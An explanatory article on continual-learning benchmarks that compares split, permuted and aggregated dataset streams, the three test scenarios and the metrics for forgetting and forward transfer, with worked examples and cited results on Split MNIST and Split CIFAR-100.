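# Splitting one dataset or combining many as a test of continual learning

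## What are the two ways of building a continual-learning benchmark?

Continual learning is the branch of machine learning that trains a model on data arriving in sequence, with the aim that the model gains new abilities and keeps the old ones. In ordinary training, the model runs many times through one fixed, shuffled dataset. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) note in their review chapter *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that when new data arrive later, companies tend to retrain the whole network from scratch on everything, despite the cost.

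Researchers compare continual-learning methods on a benchmark, which consists of a stream (an ordered sequence of training data) and a rule for testing. They usually divide the stream into tasks, which are blocks of data that the learner sees one at a time and is scored on separately. Most benchmarks use existing data. A split benchmark divides one dataset into tasks, while an aggregated benchmark combines several datasets and uses each as a task.

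### Why a network loses the earlier task

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the adjustable numbers on its connections, and normally uses the same weights for every task. Training moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answers are. Once training moves on to a second task, only errors on that task count towards the loss, so the weights can move away from the values that suited the first.

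Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, illustrate this with a network that has just two weights. After the first task, the weights sit at a low point of the first loss. Training on the second task then moves both weights to a point where the second loss is low but the first is high. The network could have reached another point, where both losses are low, by holding still the weight that mattered more for the first task and moving only the other.

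In *Compete to Compute*, Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (2013) split MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits, into two tasks, the digits 0 to 4 and the digits 5 to 9. They trained a network on the first task and saved its output head, the final layer that turns the network's internal features into class scores. Then they attached a new head, trained on the second task, put the saved head back and tested on the first task again. In a network of rectified linear units (units that pass on positive signals and block negative ones), the error on the digits 0 to 4 rose from 1.30% to 16.63%. With the older sigmoid units it rose from 1.38% to 57.84%, where guessing at random among five digits gives 80%. The saved head had not changed, so the damage was in the layers below it. In the paper's proposed design, units compete in pairs and only the stronger one fires, and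 the error rose to 6.12%.

Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi point out that the same network can learn both tasks if they alternate during training, so a lack of room in the network does not explain the forgetting. They also recall that Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the many small weight changes would largely cancel out and leave old tasks nearly intact. McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990) found otherwise, and McCloskey and Cohen called the effect catastrophic because it was so much worse than forgetting in people.

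Benchmark results mostly compare two families of methods for reducing forgetting. One, replay, mixes stored examples of earlier tasks into later training. *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (Hsu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) used training batches of 128 images, with 64 new ones and 64 from a memory of about 1,100 old ones. Some versions of replay store no images and instead train a second network to generate imitations of the old ones.

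A regularisation method instead penalises changes to weights or outputs that mattered for earlier tasks. Zenke and colleagues call theirs synaptic intelligence, and while the network learns a new task it minimises

$$L_{\text{new}} + c\sum_k \Omega_k\,(\theta_k^{\text{old}} - \theta_k)^2$$

Here $L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the new task, $\theta_k$ is the current value of weight $k$, $\theta_k^{\text{old}}$ is its value when the previous task ended, and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. The larger the importance $\Omega_k$, the more strongly the penalty pulls that weight back to its old value. To compute $\Omega_k$, Zenke and colleagues record how much the movement of weight $k$ reduced the loss during each task, divide by the square of the distance the weight moved (plus a small constant, in case it hardly moved), and add up the results over all past tasks.

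Elastic weight consolidation (Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2017) uses a penalty of the same form, but it estimates each weight's importance only once, at the end of a task. The estimate comes from the Fisher information, which indicates how much a small change in a weight would affect the loss. Learning without forgetting, by Li and Hoiem, penalises changes in the network's outputs. It keeps a copy of the old network and trains the new one to give similar outputs to that copy on the new task's images.

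### Cutting up or transforming one dataset

The usual form of Split MNIST comes from Zenke and colleagues. They split the images into five tasks, each with two consecutive digits: 0 and 1, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, 6 and 7, 8 and 9. Each task has roughly 12,000 training images and 2,000 test images. The network trains on the zeros and ones, then on the twos and threes without access to the zeros and ones, and so on. After each task, the experimenter tests it on all the pairs so far. The pairing is arbitrary. In *Three types of incremental learning*, van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) assigned digits to tasks at random and ran each experiment 20 times with different random seeds.

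Split CIFAR-100 does the same with photographs. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of everyday things and animals, with 500 training and 100 test images per class, all in colour and 32 pixels square. The classes can be split into ten groups of ten, which gives tasks of 5,000 training images each, or twenty groups of five, which gives tasks of 2,500.

Credit for splitting CIFAR-100 is divided. Dziadzio, Yıldız and colleagues (2023), in *Infinite dSprites for Disentangled Continual Learning*, name Zenke and colleagues, who used only half of the classes. Their network first learned all of CIFAR-10, a related dataset with ten classes, and then five tasks of ten CIFAR-100 classes each. A few months earlier, Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2016), in *iCaRL*, had complained that the field had no agreed procedure and proposed one that uses all 100 classes. They put the classes in a fixed random order,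 trained on them in batches of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50, and after each batch tested on every class the network had seen.

The random order has since become a convention. According to the survey *Class-Incremental Learning* (2023), researchers shuffle the classes with the random seed 1993. Then they either give every task the same number of classes or put half of all classes into the first task and spread the rest evenly. The survey writes "Base-50, Inc-10" for 50 classes first and ten at a time afterwards, so 100 classes make six tasks. Others average over several orders. *End-to-End Incremental Learning* (2018), for example, reports mean accuracies over five random orders. Shuffling ignores what the classes are. In *Tree-CNN* (2018), the first group of ten includes kangaroo, bridge, lawn mower and poppy. Split CIFAR-100 remains in use. *Prototype Latent World Model Replay for Class-Incremental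 Learning* (2026) uses it in steps of 5, 10 and 20 classes.

Permuted MNIST uses the whole dataset in every task, with all ten digits and all 60,000 training images. It comes from a two-task experiment by Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013) in *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks*. They wanted two tasks with the same underlying structure but different input formats, and compared this to learning Italian after Spanish, where the grammar carries over and the words change. To build a task, researchers draw a random rearrangement of the pixel positions and apply it to every training and test image. A 7 keeps its label but now looks like scattered dots. For the next task, they draw a new rearrangement and apply it to the original images.

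Zenke and colleagues used ten such tasks. A random number generator produces the tasks, so there can be many more, and *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) uses up to 800. The networks in those experiments have no convolutional layers, which detect patterns among neighbouring pixels, because the shuffle destroys those patterns.

Rotated MNIST, introduced by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato in 2017, rotates the digits by a fixed angle in each task and leaves their shapes intact. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2025), a replication study that shares its title with Kirkpatrick's paper, the ten tasks run from 0° to 90° in steps of 10°. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Jeon and colleagues (2024) describe how such benchmarks are generally made, by taking a dataset collected for ordinary training and changing it at chosen points.

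### Stringing several datasets together

The first step in building an aggregated benchmark is choosing the datasets, which determines how different the tasks will be. A well-known small example is 5-datasets, which Sodhani, Faramarzi and colleagues (2022) describe in *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning*. It contains CIFAR-10, MNIST, SVHN (house numbers from street photographs), notMNIST (letters in many typefaces) and Fashion-MNIST (articles of clothing), each with ten classes. Two larger collections are the Visual Decathlon, with ten image datasets, and NEVIS'22, with 106 tasks.

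Next, the data have to fit one network. The 5-datasets benchmark mixes colour images 32 pixels square with grey images 28 pixels square, so the builder has to enlarge or pad the grey images and copy their values into three colour channels. The MNIST Fellowship avoids this work by combining MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters), which are all grey and the same size.

Goodfellow and colleagues had a harder case in 2013, when they paired MNIST with the task of classifying Amazon product reviews as positive or negative. Each review was a list of 5,000 features, while an MNIST image has 784 pixels. They compressed the reviews to the same size as the images with principal component analysis, a standard way of reducing many numbers to fewer. Because the review task has two possible answers, they kept only two of the ten digits. They also discarded part of the MNIST validation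 set, the images used for tuning and for deciding when to stop training, so that both tasks had the same number of validation examples.

The builder must then choose an order for the datasets, and those from unrelated sources seldom have a natural one. Existing datasets also vary in size, whereas the classes in a split benchmark usually have about equal numbers of images. The stream that Zenke and colleagues built from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 is a small-scale example, since its first task has ten times as many examples per class as the later ones.

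Finally, each dataset has its own labels. The builder usually keeps them separate, so that class 3 in one task is unrelated to class 3 in another, and gives the network one output head per dataset. If two datasets have the same classes, the builder can merge their labels instead. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi mention a stream with the ten MNIST digits as one task and the ten SVHN digits as another.

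| | Split | Permuted or rotated | Aggregated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the data | One dataset | One dataset, reused for every task | Several existing datasets |
| What changes between tasks | The classes | The form of the input; the classes stay | Inputs, classes and usually task size |
| Maximum length | The number of classes (50 tasks from CIFAR-100 at two classes each) | No practical limit for permutations; researchers have run 800 | The number of suitable datasets (106 tasks in NEVIS'22) |
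| Cost | One download; the tasks together take as much training data as the original | One download and a few lines of code; every task adds a full dataset of training | Collection and conversion for each dataset; training grows with every addition |
| Who decides the order | The class numbering or a random seed | A random seed, or the chosen angles | The builder |

A third kind of benchmark orders its data by how or when they were recorded. For CORe50, Lomonaco and Maltoni filmed 50 household objects in 11 sessions with different backgrounds and lighting. CLEAR and CLOC arrange internet photographs by date.

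### What the network must answer at test time

A continual-learning benchmark needs test conditions as well as a data stream. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) distinguishes three conditions, which differ in how they treat task identity, meaning which task a test example belongs to. Hsu and colleagues independently arrived at nearly the same scheme.

Suppose a network has been trained on all five tasks of Split MNIST, and the test image is a handwritten 5. In task-incremental learning, the network is told that the image belongs to the third task, so it only has to choose between 4 and 5. In domain-incremental learning, it isn't told the task and only has to decide whether the digit is the first or second of its pair. If the pairs are consecutive digits, this amounts to telling even digits from odd ones. In class-incremental learning, it isn't told the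 task either, but it has to identify the digit from all ten. Random guessing would be right half the time in the first two scenarios and a tenth of the time in the third.

Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias put this formally, with $x$ as the input, $c$ as the task and $y$ as the label within the task. A task-incremental learner has to find $y$ from $x$ and $c$, a domain-incremental learner has to find $y$ from $x$ alone, and a class-incremental learner has to find both $c$ and $y$ from $x$.

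The output layer usually depends on the condition. When task identity is given, the common design is multi-headed, with a separate head for each task. Split MNIST then has five heads of two units each, and Split CIFAR-100 in ten tasks has ten heads of ten. Without task identity, all tasks share one head. In the domain-incremental condition, this head has two units for Split MNIST and ten for Split CIFAR-100. In the class-incremental condition, it has ten and 100 units, respectively.

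Five heads of two and one head of ten contain the same number of units, and the difference lies in which units compete. The network turns its raw scores $z$ into probabilities with the softmax function,

$$p(o \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_o}}{\sum_{j \in A} e^{z_j}}$$

where $o$ is one output unit and $A$ is the set of units that count for this image. Say the scores for our handwritten 5 are 1 for the digit 4, 3 for the digit 5 and 4 for the digit 9. With heads, $A$ holds only the digits 4 and 5, and the network answers 5 with a probability of 88%. With a single head the 9 competes as well, and the same scores give the wrong answer.

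Van de Ven and Tolias distinguish the test condition from the network's head, although papers often call Split MNIST "multi-headed" or "single-headed" as if the two were the same. They do so because the head is part of the network's design, and a network can use task identity in other ways. For example, context-dependent gating, one method in their comparison, switches off a different random set of hidden units for each task. With task identity, one can even train a separate network for every task, which prevents forgetting entirely.

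In principle, any of the streams above can be used under each condition. Permuted MNIST fits the domain-incremental condition most naturally, because the network only has to identify the digit, whatever the permutation. In the class-incremental condition it must also identify the permutation, so ten permutations make 100 classes. Streams of different datasets mostly appear in the task-incremental condition, with one head per dataset, and Hsu and colleagues list them as a common way to create this condition.

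All three definitions concern only the test. During training, the learner normally receives a signal when one task ends and the next begins, and some methods depend on it. Elastic weight consolidation, for instance, needs it to determine when to compute the Fisher information and save the old weights.

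## How are forgetting and transfer calculated?

Most published scores are calculated from one table of test results, whatever the stream and the test condition. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) proposed the usual version. Each time the learner finishes a task, the experimenter tests it on every task in the stream, including those still to come, and records the accuracies as a new row. The entry $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$, so a stream of $T$ tasks gives a $T \times T$ matrix.

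This invented example has three tasks, with scores in percent. The bottom line, which isn't part of the matrix, gives the scores of three separate models, each trained on one task alone.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 90 | | |
| After task 2 | 70 | 85 | |
| After task 3 | 60 | 75 | 88 |
| Single-task model | 90 | 80 | 80 |

Each column shows how the learner's performance on one task changes over training. The diagonal (90, 85, 88) shows how well the learner did on each task just after training on it. The cells above the diagonal are for tasks the learner has not yet trained on, and many papers leave them out.

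### Average accuracy and forgetting

The final average accuracy is the mean of the last row:

$$\text{ACC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} R_{T,j}$$

In the example, this is (60 + 75 + 88) / 3 = 74.3. Díaz-Rodríguez, Filliat and colleagues (2018), in *Don't forget, there is more than forgetting*, instead averaged the diagonal and everything below it, because they thought a learner should perform well throughout the stream. Their version gives 78 here because it includes the early scores.

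Backward transfer compares each task's final score with its score just after training:

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,j} - R_{j,j}\right)$$

Accuracy fell by 30 points on task 1 and by 10 on task 2, so backward transfer is −20. The formula leaves out the last task because no tasks come after it. Backward transfer can also be positive. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method stores some examples of each task and blocks weight changes that would increase the loss on them. It reached +5 points on Rotated MNIST with one pass through the training images.

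Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, objected that the score just after training is not always a task's best. In their example, the accuracy on one task is 70%, 80%, 60% and 50% at four successive points. Backward transfer records a loss of 20 points, although the learner had at one stage reached 80%. They therefore measure forgetting from the best earlier score:

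$$F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(\max_{j \le l \le T-1} R_{l,j} - R_{T,j}\right)$$

This gives 30 points for their example. In the table above, performance on both tasks peaked just after training, so $F$ is 20, which is backward transfer with the opposite sign.

The maximum-based formula is still in use, as in *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026), but the details vary between papers, so a reader has to check the formula before comparing numbers. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) includes the final score in the maximum, so forgetting cannot drop below zero, and a task that improved during later training counts the same as one that stayed level. *Low-Rank Adapters Initialization via Gradient Surgery for Continual Learning* (Pasquali, Barros and colleagues, 2026) divides the total loss by $T$ instead of $T-1$,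 which changes the example's result from 20 points to 13.3. It also uses "Average Performance" for the mean of the diagonal, 87.7 here, while the survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) uses the same name for the mean of the last row, 74.3.

### Two meanings of forward transfer

Forward transfer is how much learning earlier tasks helps with a new one, and researchers measure it in two ways that can give unrelated results.

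Lopez-Paz and Ranzato test the learner on a task before it trains on that task, and subtract the accuracy $b_j$ of an untrained network:

$$\text{FWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=2}^{T}\left(R_{j-1,j} - b_j\right)$$

If the network in the example scored 14% on task 2 straight after task 1, and an untrained network scored 10%, task 2 would contribute 4 points. This zero-shot forward transfer, measured before any training on the task, makes sense when tasks share their labels. For example, a network that has learned digits tilted by 10° may well recognise some at 20°. It makes little sense when each task brings new classes, because the network has no way to know which output stands for which class. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues dropped the subtraction and averaged all the entries above the diagonal. On Split CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, the five training strategies they compared all scored exactly 10%,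 the rate for guessing among ten classes. *FreeMOCA* (2026), which applies continual learning to malicious software, still defines forward transfer as this average.

The other measure lets the learner train on the new task and compares the result with a model that trained on that task alone. With $S_j$ as the single-task model's accuracy, the gain on task $j$ is

$$G_j = R_{j,j} - S_j$$

In the example, the gain is 85 − 80 = +5 on task 2 and 88 − 80 = +8 on task 3, a mean of +6.5. *Building a Subspace of Policies for Scalable Continual Learning* (2022) uses this plain difference but averages over all tasks. The first task adds a zero because no task comes before it, so the mean here would be +4.3. A network can have a large gain and no zero-shot transfer if its earlier training gave it useful features but it still needs examples to learn which new labels go with them.

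Final accuracy also misses speed, since two learners may both end at 90% when one got there in half the time. Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Continual World*, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, therefore compare whole training curves:

$$\text{FT}_j = \frac{A_j - A_j^{\text{ref}}}{1 - A_j^{\text{ref}}}$$

where $A_j$ is the learner's average success rate (between 0 and 1) over the training period for task $j$, and $A_j^{\text{ref}}$ is the same average for a single-task run. The denominator is the room left for improvement. Raising the average from 0.6 to 0.7 counts as 0.25, while raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 counts as 0.125. If the single-task run succeeds from the first step, the denominator is zero and the measure is undefined, so Wołczyk and colleagues leave out trivial tasks. *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks* (2026) also measures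 learning speed against learning from scratch, though only on the last task, which combines the earlier ones.

Chaudhry and colleagues used a different reference, a model trained jointly on all the data so far. They call the shortfall from this model *intransigence*, the inability to learn a new task. If such a model scored 92% on task 3, the learner's intransigence on that task would be 4 points, even though it scored 8 points higher than the single-task model. A forward-transfer figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also states the reference model.

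### The same predictions in different groups

If tasks 1 and 2 have equally large test sets and we merge them into a single task without changing any of the network's predictions, the learner finishes the merged task when it used to finish task 2. Its accuracy on the merged task is (70 + 85) / 2 = 77.5 at that point and (60 + 75) / 2 = 67.5 at the end of the stream.

| | Three tasks | Tasks 1 and 2 merged |
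|---|---|---|
| Final average accuracy | 74.3 | 77.75 |
| Backward transfer | −20 | −10 |
| Mean gain after the first task | +6.5 | +8 |

Backward transfer has halved because the drop on task 1 from 90 to 70 now happens within the merged task, before accuracy on that task is first measured. Average accuracy has risen because the two weaker tasks now count once instead of twice. If the three original test sets are the same size, the network still classifies 74.3% of all test images correctly, so weighting tasks by their size would undo the change in average accuracy but not the change in backward transfer.

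Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* that forgetting and transfer can change with the task boundaries even when the learner ignores them and its predictions stay the same, because the boundaries determine the rows and columns of the matrix. Methods that act at a boundary, such as elastic weight consolidation, also train differently when the boundaries move. In *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026) found that forgetting changed substantially when they divided one record of network traffic into tasks of 9, 30 or 44 days.

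### Averages over one dataset and over several

All the averages above weight each task equally. This is not a problem for Split CIFAR-100 in ten tasks. Every task has ten classes and 1,000 test images, so the mean accuracy over tasks equals the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly. The average also treats tasks as similarly hard. Random grouping makes that roughly true, although a task may by chance receive classes that are difficult to tell apart. Differences in difficulty affect backward transfer and the gain less, because each compares two scores on the same task.

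Even with one dataset, the assumption of equal difficulty fails in class-incremental learning, because each new task adds classes to choose from. *New metrics for analyzing continual learners* (Michel, Chierchia and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a classifier that guesses at random on five tasks of two classes. Its accuracy on the first task is 50% at the start and 10% at the end, when there are ten classes. The maximum-based formula gives it an average forgetting of 16 points, though it never learned anything. In the task-incremental condition, it would always choose between two classes, so its forgetting would be zero.

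Michel and colleagues propose rescaling accuracy and forgetting by the scores of a random classifier. This makes different moments in training easier to compare, but they set the scale to leave the values at the end of the stream unchanged, so the final forgetting score still includes the 16 points.

When a stream combines several datasets, it matters whether the tasks are weighted equally. In the stream that Zenke and colleagues built, the CIFAR-10 task has 10,000 test images and each of the five later tasks has 1,000, so CIFAR-10 supplies two thirds of the images but counts for a sixth of the average. Equal weighting may be what the experimenter wants if each dataset stands for a separate ability, but the average is then no longer the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly.

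A point of accuracy also means different things on different datasets. Going from 98% to 99% halves the errors, while going from 50% to 51% removes one error in fifty. A fall from 70% to 50% counts as a loss of 20 points on any dataset, but it leaves the network no better than guessing on a dataset with two classes and still far above the 1% expected from guessing on one with 100.

*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) notes that a simple average gives more weight to tasks with more room for improvement. Average forgetting can instead be dominated by easy datasets, because a dataset on which the learner reached 95% can lose far more points than one on which it reached 30%. Language benchmarks may also average different kinds of score. Pasquali and colleagues, for example, score some tasks by exact match and others by ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference text reappears in the answer.

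The plain mean of scores across datasets can be a reasonable way to rank models. *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (2019) compared it with seven other ways of combining scores from varied image datasets, such as averaging ranks. All of them put the models in much the same order, with a rank correlation above 0.87, where 1 means an identical order. However, that study did not train models on one dataset after another, so its result is not evidence about average forgetting. Instead of a mean, the Visual Decathlon awards points on each dataset for beating a baseline error.

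### Why low forgetting can mean that little was learned

A learner can only forget what it has learned, so a low forgetting score may come from good memory or from poor learning. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's results on Rotated MNIST, with 20 tasks of 1,000 training images each, include both cases. They trained one network on the tasks in sequence, without any protection against forgetting, and varied the number of passes over each task's images.

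| Passes per task | Final average accuracy | Backward transfer | Accuracy just after training (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | −8 | about 61% |
| 2 | 49% | −25 | about 73% |
| 5 | 43% | −40 | about 81% |

The last column is calculated by adding the lost points back to the final accuracy. When trained for one pass over the data, the network forgot little, partly because it had learned each task poorly. Longer training lowered the final accuracy by only 10 points, much less than one would expect from the 32-point change in backward transfer.

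Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also trained a separate small network for each task. These networks have zero backward transfer because later tasks don't change their weights. After five passes, they averaged 67% accuracy, compared with 89% for Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's own method, which had a backward transfer of −2. Ranking the methods by forgetting alone would put the separate networks first.

The same thing happens with language models. Pasquali and colleagues trained a model on the six tasks of TRACE, a benchmark that includes summarising meetings, writing code and answering science questions. They used LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small added matrices. With the standard starting values for these matrices, the mean score was 10.2 out of 100 when each task was tested just after training on it and 10.3 when all six were tested at the end, so forgetting was slightly negative. One version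 of their method, which chooses starting values that conflict less with earlier tasks, scored 16.7 just after each task and 15.6 at the end, so it forgot more but still finished 5.3 points higher.

Regularisation methods can produce low forgetting in this way by design. Chaudhry and colleagues note that a strong penalty on changing the weights protects old tasks but leaves the network less able to learn new ones. This also reduces the gain over a single-task model, and Wołczyk and colleagues found that many methods lowered forward transfer as they reduced forgetting.

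Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Is forgetting less a good inductive bias for forward transfer?*, argue that the gain mixes the usefulness of what the network has learned with the effect of the restrictions a method places on further training. To measure only the usefulness, they freeze a copy of the network when a new task arrives and train a temporary linear classifier on its features, with a few examples per class. By this measure, the methods that forgot less on Split CIFAR-100 also transferred better. The measure shows how useful the features are for the next task, but not how well the restricted learner will do on it.

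Another proposal is to divide each loss by the score it started from:

$$F_j^{\text{rel}} = \frac{R_{j,j} - R_{T,j}}{R_{j,j}}$$

Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (*The Importance of Being Lazy*, 2025) average this relative drop because they compare networks with very different accuracies, where raw drops have misled earlier researchers. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) reports it to adjust for tasks scored on different scales. A fall from 90% to 72% is larger in percentage points than a fall from 40% to 28% (18 against 12), but smaller as a relative drop (20% against 30%).

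Relative forgetting, however, ignores the guessing rate. On a two-class task, a fall from 90% to 60% counts as a loss of one third, but the network has lost three quarters of its advantage over guessing. Relative forgetting also doesn't measure how well the network learned the tasks. The standard LoRA run on TRACE has a relative forgetting of about zero too, but its scores are low both just after training and at the end of the stream.

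## What does a split dataset show about forgetting?

Split MNIST trains a network on zeros and ones, then on twos and threes, and so on, without returning to earlier digits. No application would deliver data this way, but researchers use Split MNIST and Split CIFAR-100 because they hold almost everything constant except the order of training. Within each dataset, all the images come from one collection, have the same size and went through the same labelling, and the classes are equal or nearly equal in size. If accuracy on zeros and ones falls while the network trains on later pairs, blurrier images or less reliable labels in those pairs can't explain the drop.

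Training on the same images in shuffled order serves as a control for a split dataset. Hsu and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 400 units on Split MNIST in the class-incremental condition, where it must choose among all ten digits. Its final accuracy was 19.7% when it learned the pairs of digits one after another and 97.5% when it learned all ten together. The images and the network were the same, so the gap of 78 points comes from the order of training. Joint training can also serve as a control for a stream of different datasets, but the size of the drop there may depend on the image type, the number of classes or the amount of data, which all change at once.

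The domain-incremental version is even more tightly controlled. All five tasks share one head with two units, and each unit is the correct answer about equally often in every task. Only the digits that the two labels stand for change from task to task.

Split benchmarks also take little compute. Hsu and colleagues trained for four passes per task and averaged each score over ten runs. Testing the 11 methods they ran themselves under three conditions took 330 runs, not counting the search for good settings. *Temporal-Difference Variational Continual Learning* (2024) defends the MNIST benchmarks because quick runs on modest networks suit university research.

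### Five requirements for a sound test

A controlled experiment can still test the wrong thing. Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, argued that the usual experiments made regularisation methods look better than they were. They began with situations in which someone might need continual learning. One was a hospital that refines a diagnostic model from another hospital whose patient data may not leave the building. Another was a Mars rover that meets new terrain and must still be able to drive on the old. From these they derived five requirements:

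- Later inputs resemble earlier ones closely enough that the network sometimes confidently mistakes a new class for an old one.
- All tasks share one output head.
- The network does not receive task identity at test time.
- The learner cannot go back and retrain on old tasks without limit.
- The stream has more than two tasks.

Farquhar and Gal accept that researchers may have good reason to drop a requirement, but want them to say so prominently in their papers. Split MNIST with a single head of ten units meets all five requirements, and they recommend it as the simplest test that does. Most earlier papers had used five heads.

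They compared three kinds of method. The first was regularisation, which included elastic weight consolidation and variational continual learning (VCL). VCL stores a range of plausible values for each weight and penalises movement away from the ranges it held after the previous task. The second was a hybrid version of VCL that also kept 40 images from each task and trained on them just before testing. The third was variational generative replay (VGR), which replays generated digits instead of stored ones.

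With a single head, VCL and elastic weight consolidation classified only the most recent pair of digits correctly, so after five tasks they got about a fifth of the test images right. Storing images improved VCL, and Farquhar and Gal attributed all of the improvement to the stored images. VGR reached 96%. With five heads, all the methods did well and differed very little.

In a further experiment, they trained the networks with a single head, exactly as in the version where regularisation failed, and changed only the test. This time they masked every output except the two for the correct task, and every method succeeded. The networks that had seemed to forget the first four tasks could still tell a 0 from a 1 when the outputs for the other eight digits were masked.

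The remaining checks mattered less. Replacing MNIST with Fashion-MNIST lowered the scores but did not change the ranking of the methods, which supports the paper's argument that the field needed better experiments before harder images. The regularisation methods still failed after cycling through all five tasks five times. VCL with stored images matched VGR after two tasks but fell behind later in the stream.

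To reach its accuracy, VGR needed about 18 minutes of training plus 34 minutes for the generators, compared with 7 minutes for VCL with stored images. A shortened run took 10 minutes in total and still reached 90% accuracy. However, MNIST digits are easy to generate, and Farquhar and Gal expected the time needed to grow quickly with more complex images.

Task identity is sometimes available in practice. Farquhar and Gal argue that continual learning would then usually be unnecessary, since a separate model for each task would generally do better. But separate models cannot transfer learning between tasks, and on Rotated MNIST Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's shared network with a memory beat separate small networks. A test that provides task identity can therefore be worth running, but it mostly measures whether tasks gain from sharing a network.

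### Why regularisation fails when task identity is missing

With a shared head, the loss on each image pushes on every output unit. For unit $k$, the derivative of the loss with respect to that unit's score $z_k$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the network gives to class $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. Training moves each score against its derivative. While the network learns 8 and 9, no image has a correct answer between 0 and 7, so $y_k$ is 0 for all eight of those units and every step pushes their scores down. Nothing pushes them back up. An old 1 may then come out as a 7 or a 9, simply because the network saw those digits more recently. With separate heads, the units for 0 and 1 do not take part in later training at all.

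A penalty on weight changes resists this drift, but when Farquhar and Gal multiplied VCL's penalty by 10, 100 and 1,000, they saw no significant improvement. They concluded that the penalty is too weak and also pulls in the wrong direction.

Even a penalty that perfectly preserved what the network learned from the first task would not teach it to tell a 1 from a 7. The network could still tell a 0 from a 1, for example by the hole in the middle of the 0, but it never trains on ones and sevens together, because the ones are gone by the time the sevens arrive. Replay works because it puts old and new classes in the same batch.

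The comparison can also be made without stored images. Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations*, tested streams in which each task is a single class and the learner sees each image once. A network can minimise its loss on such a task by always giving the same answer, and the regularisation methods scored little better than a network that does so. On MNIST, elastic weight consolidation scored 10.1%, learning without forgetting 11.8% and synaptic intelligence 12.7%, compared with 10% for guessing.

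Their method, RanDumb, has no trained features. It passes each image through a fixed random transformation into many more dimensions, and keeps a running average for each class and a running estimate of how the features vary together. At test time, it compares the image with all ten averages, corrects for that variation, and picks the class with the nearest average. Because the averages do not depend on the order of the images, learning new classes does not make it forget earlier ones. RanDumb reached 98.3% on MNIST, the same as a network trained for one pass on all classes together.

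On CIFAR-100, RanDumb scored 28.6%, against 26.5% for the best continually trained method and 33.0% for joint training in one pass. On CIFAR-10, it scored 55.6%, against 58.9% for the same continually trained method. Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues call these benchmarks over-constrained. When one pass of ordinary joint training beats random features by so little, a method that learns better features can gain almost nothing on a stream with the same limits.

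### How simple baselines compare

Hsu and colleagues took as much care with plain methods as with specialised ones. One baseline was ordinary training with a different optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Another, L2, uses the same kind of penalty as elastic weight consolidation but treats every weight as equally important. They also tried plain replay with a memory of about 1,100 images, which takes up as much space as the extra numbers that online elastic weight consolidation and synaptic intelligence store.

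| Final average accuracy on Split MNIST (%) | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, Adam optimiser | 93.5 | 55.2 | 19.7 |
| Ordinary training, Adagrad optimiser | 98.1 | 58.1 | 19.8 |
| L2 | 98.2 | 66.0 | 22.5 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 97.7 | 58.9 | 19.8 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 98.6 | 64.8 | 19.7 |
| Learning without forgetting | 99.6 | 71.0 | 24.2 |
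| Replay, 1,100 images | 99.4 | 95.2 | 90.8 |
| Replay, 4,400 compressed images | 99.6 | 97.1 | 95.6 |
| All digits together | 99.5 | 98.6 | 97.5 |

In the task-incremental column, changing the optimiser from Adam to Adagrad adds 4.6 points, and also using elastic weight consolidation gives no further improvement. Hsu and colleagues suggest that Adagrad helps because it makes smaller changes to weights that past tasks used often. A paper that compares its new method only with Adam could therefore report a sizeable gain that switching to Adagrad would also have produced. Elastic weight consolidation and synaptic intelligence also needed a careful search for the right penalty strength, and their best and worst settings gave very different results.

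In the class-incremental column, the regularisation methods score about 20%, the score of a network that recognises only the last pair. The domain-incremental scores are hardly better, since guessing gives 50%. Replay scores far higher in both columns. Storing each pixel in 8 bits instead of 32 fitted four times as many images in the same space, and plain replay then beat both of the generator-based methods it was compared with, which scored 91.2% and 92.6% in the class-incremental condition.

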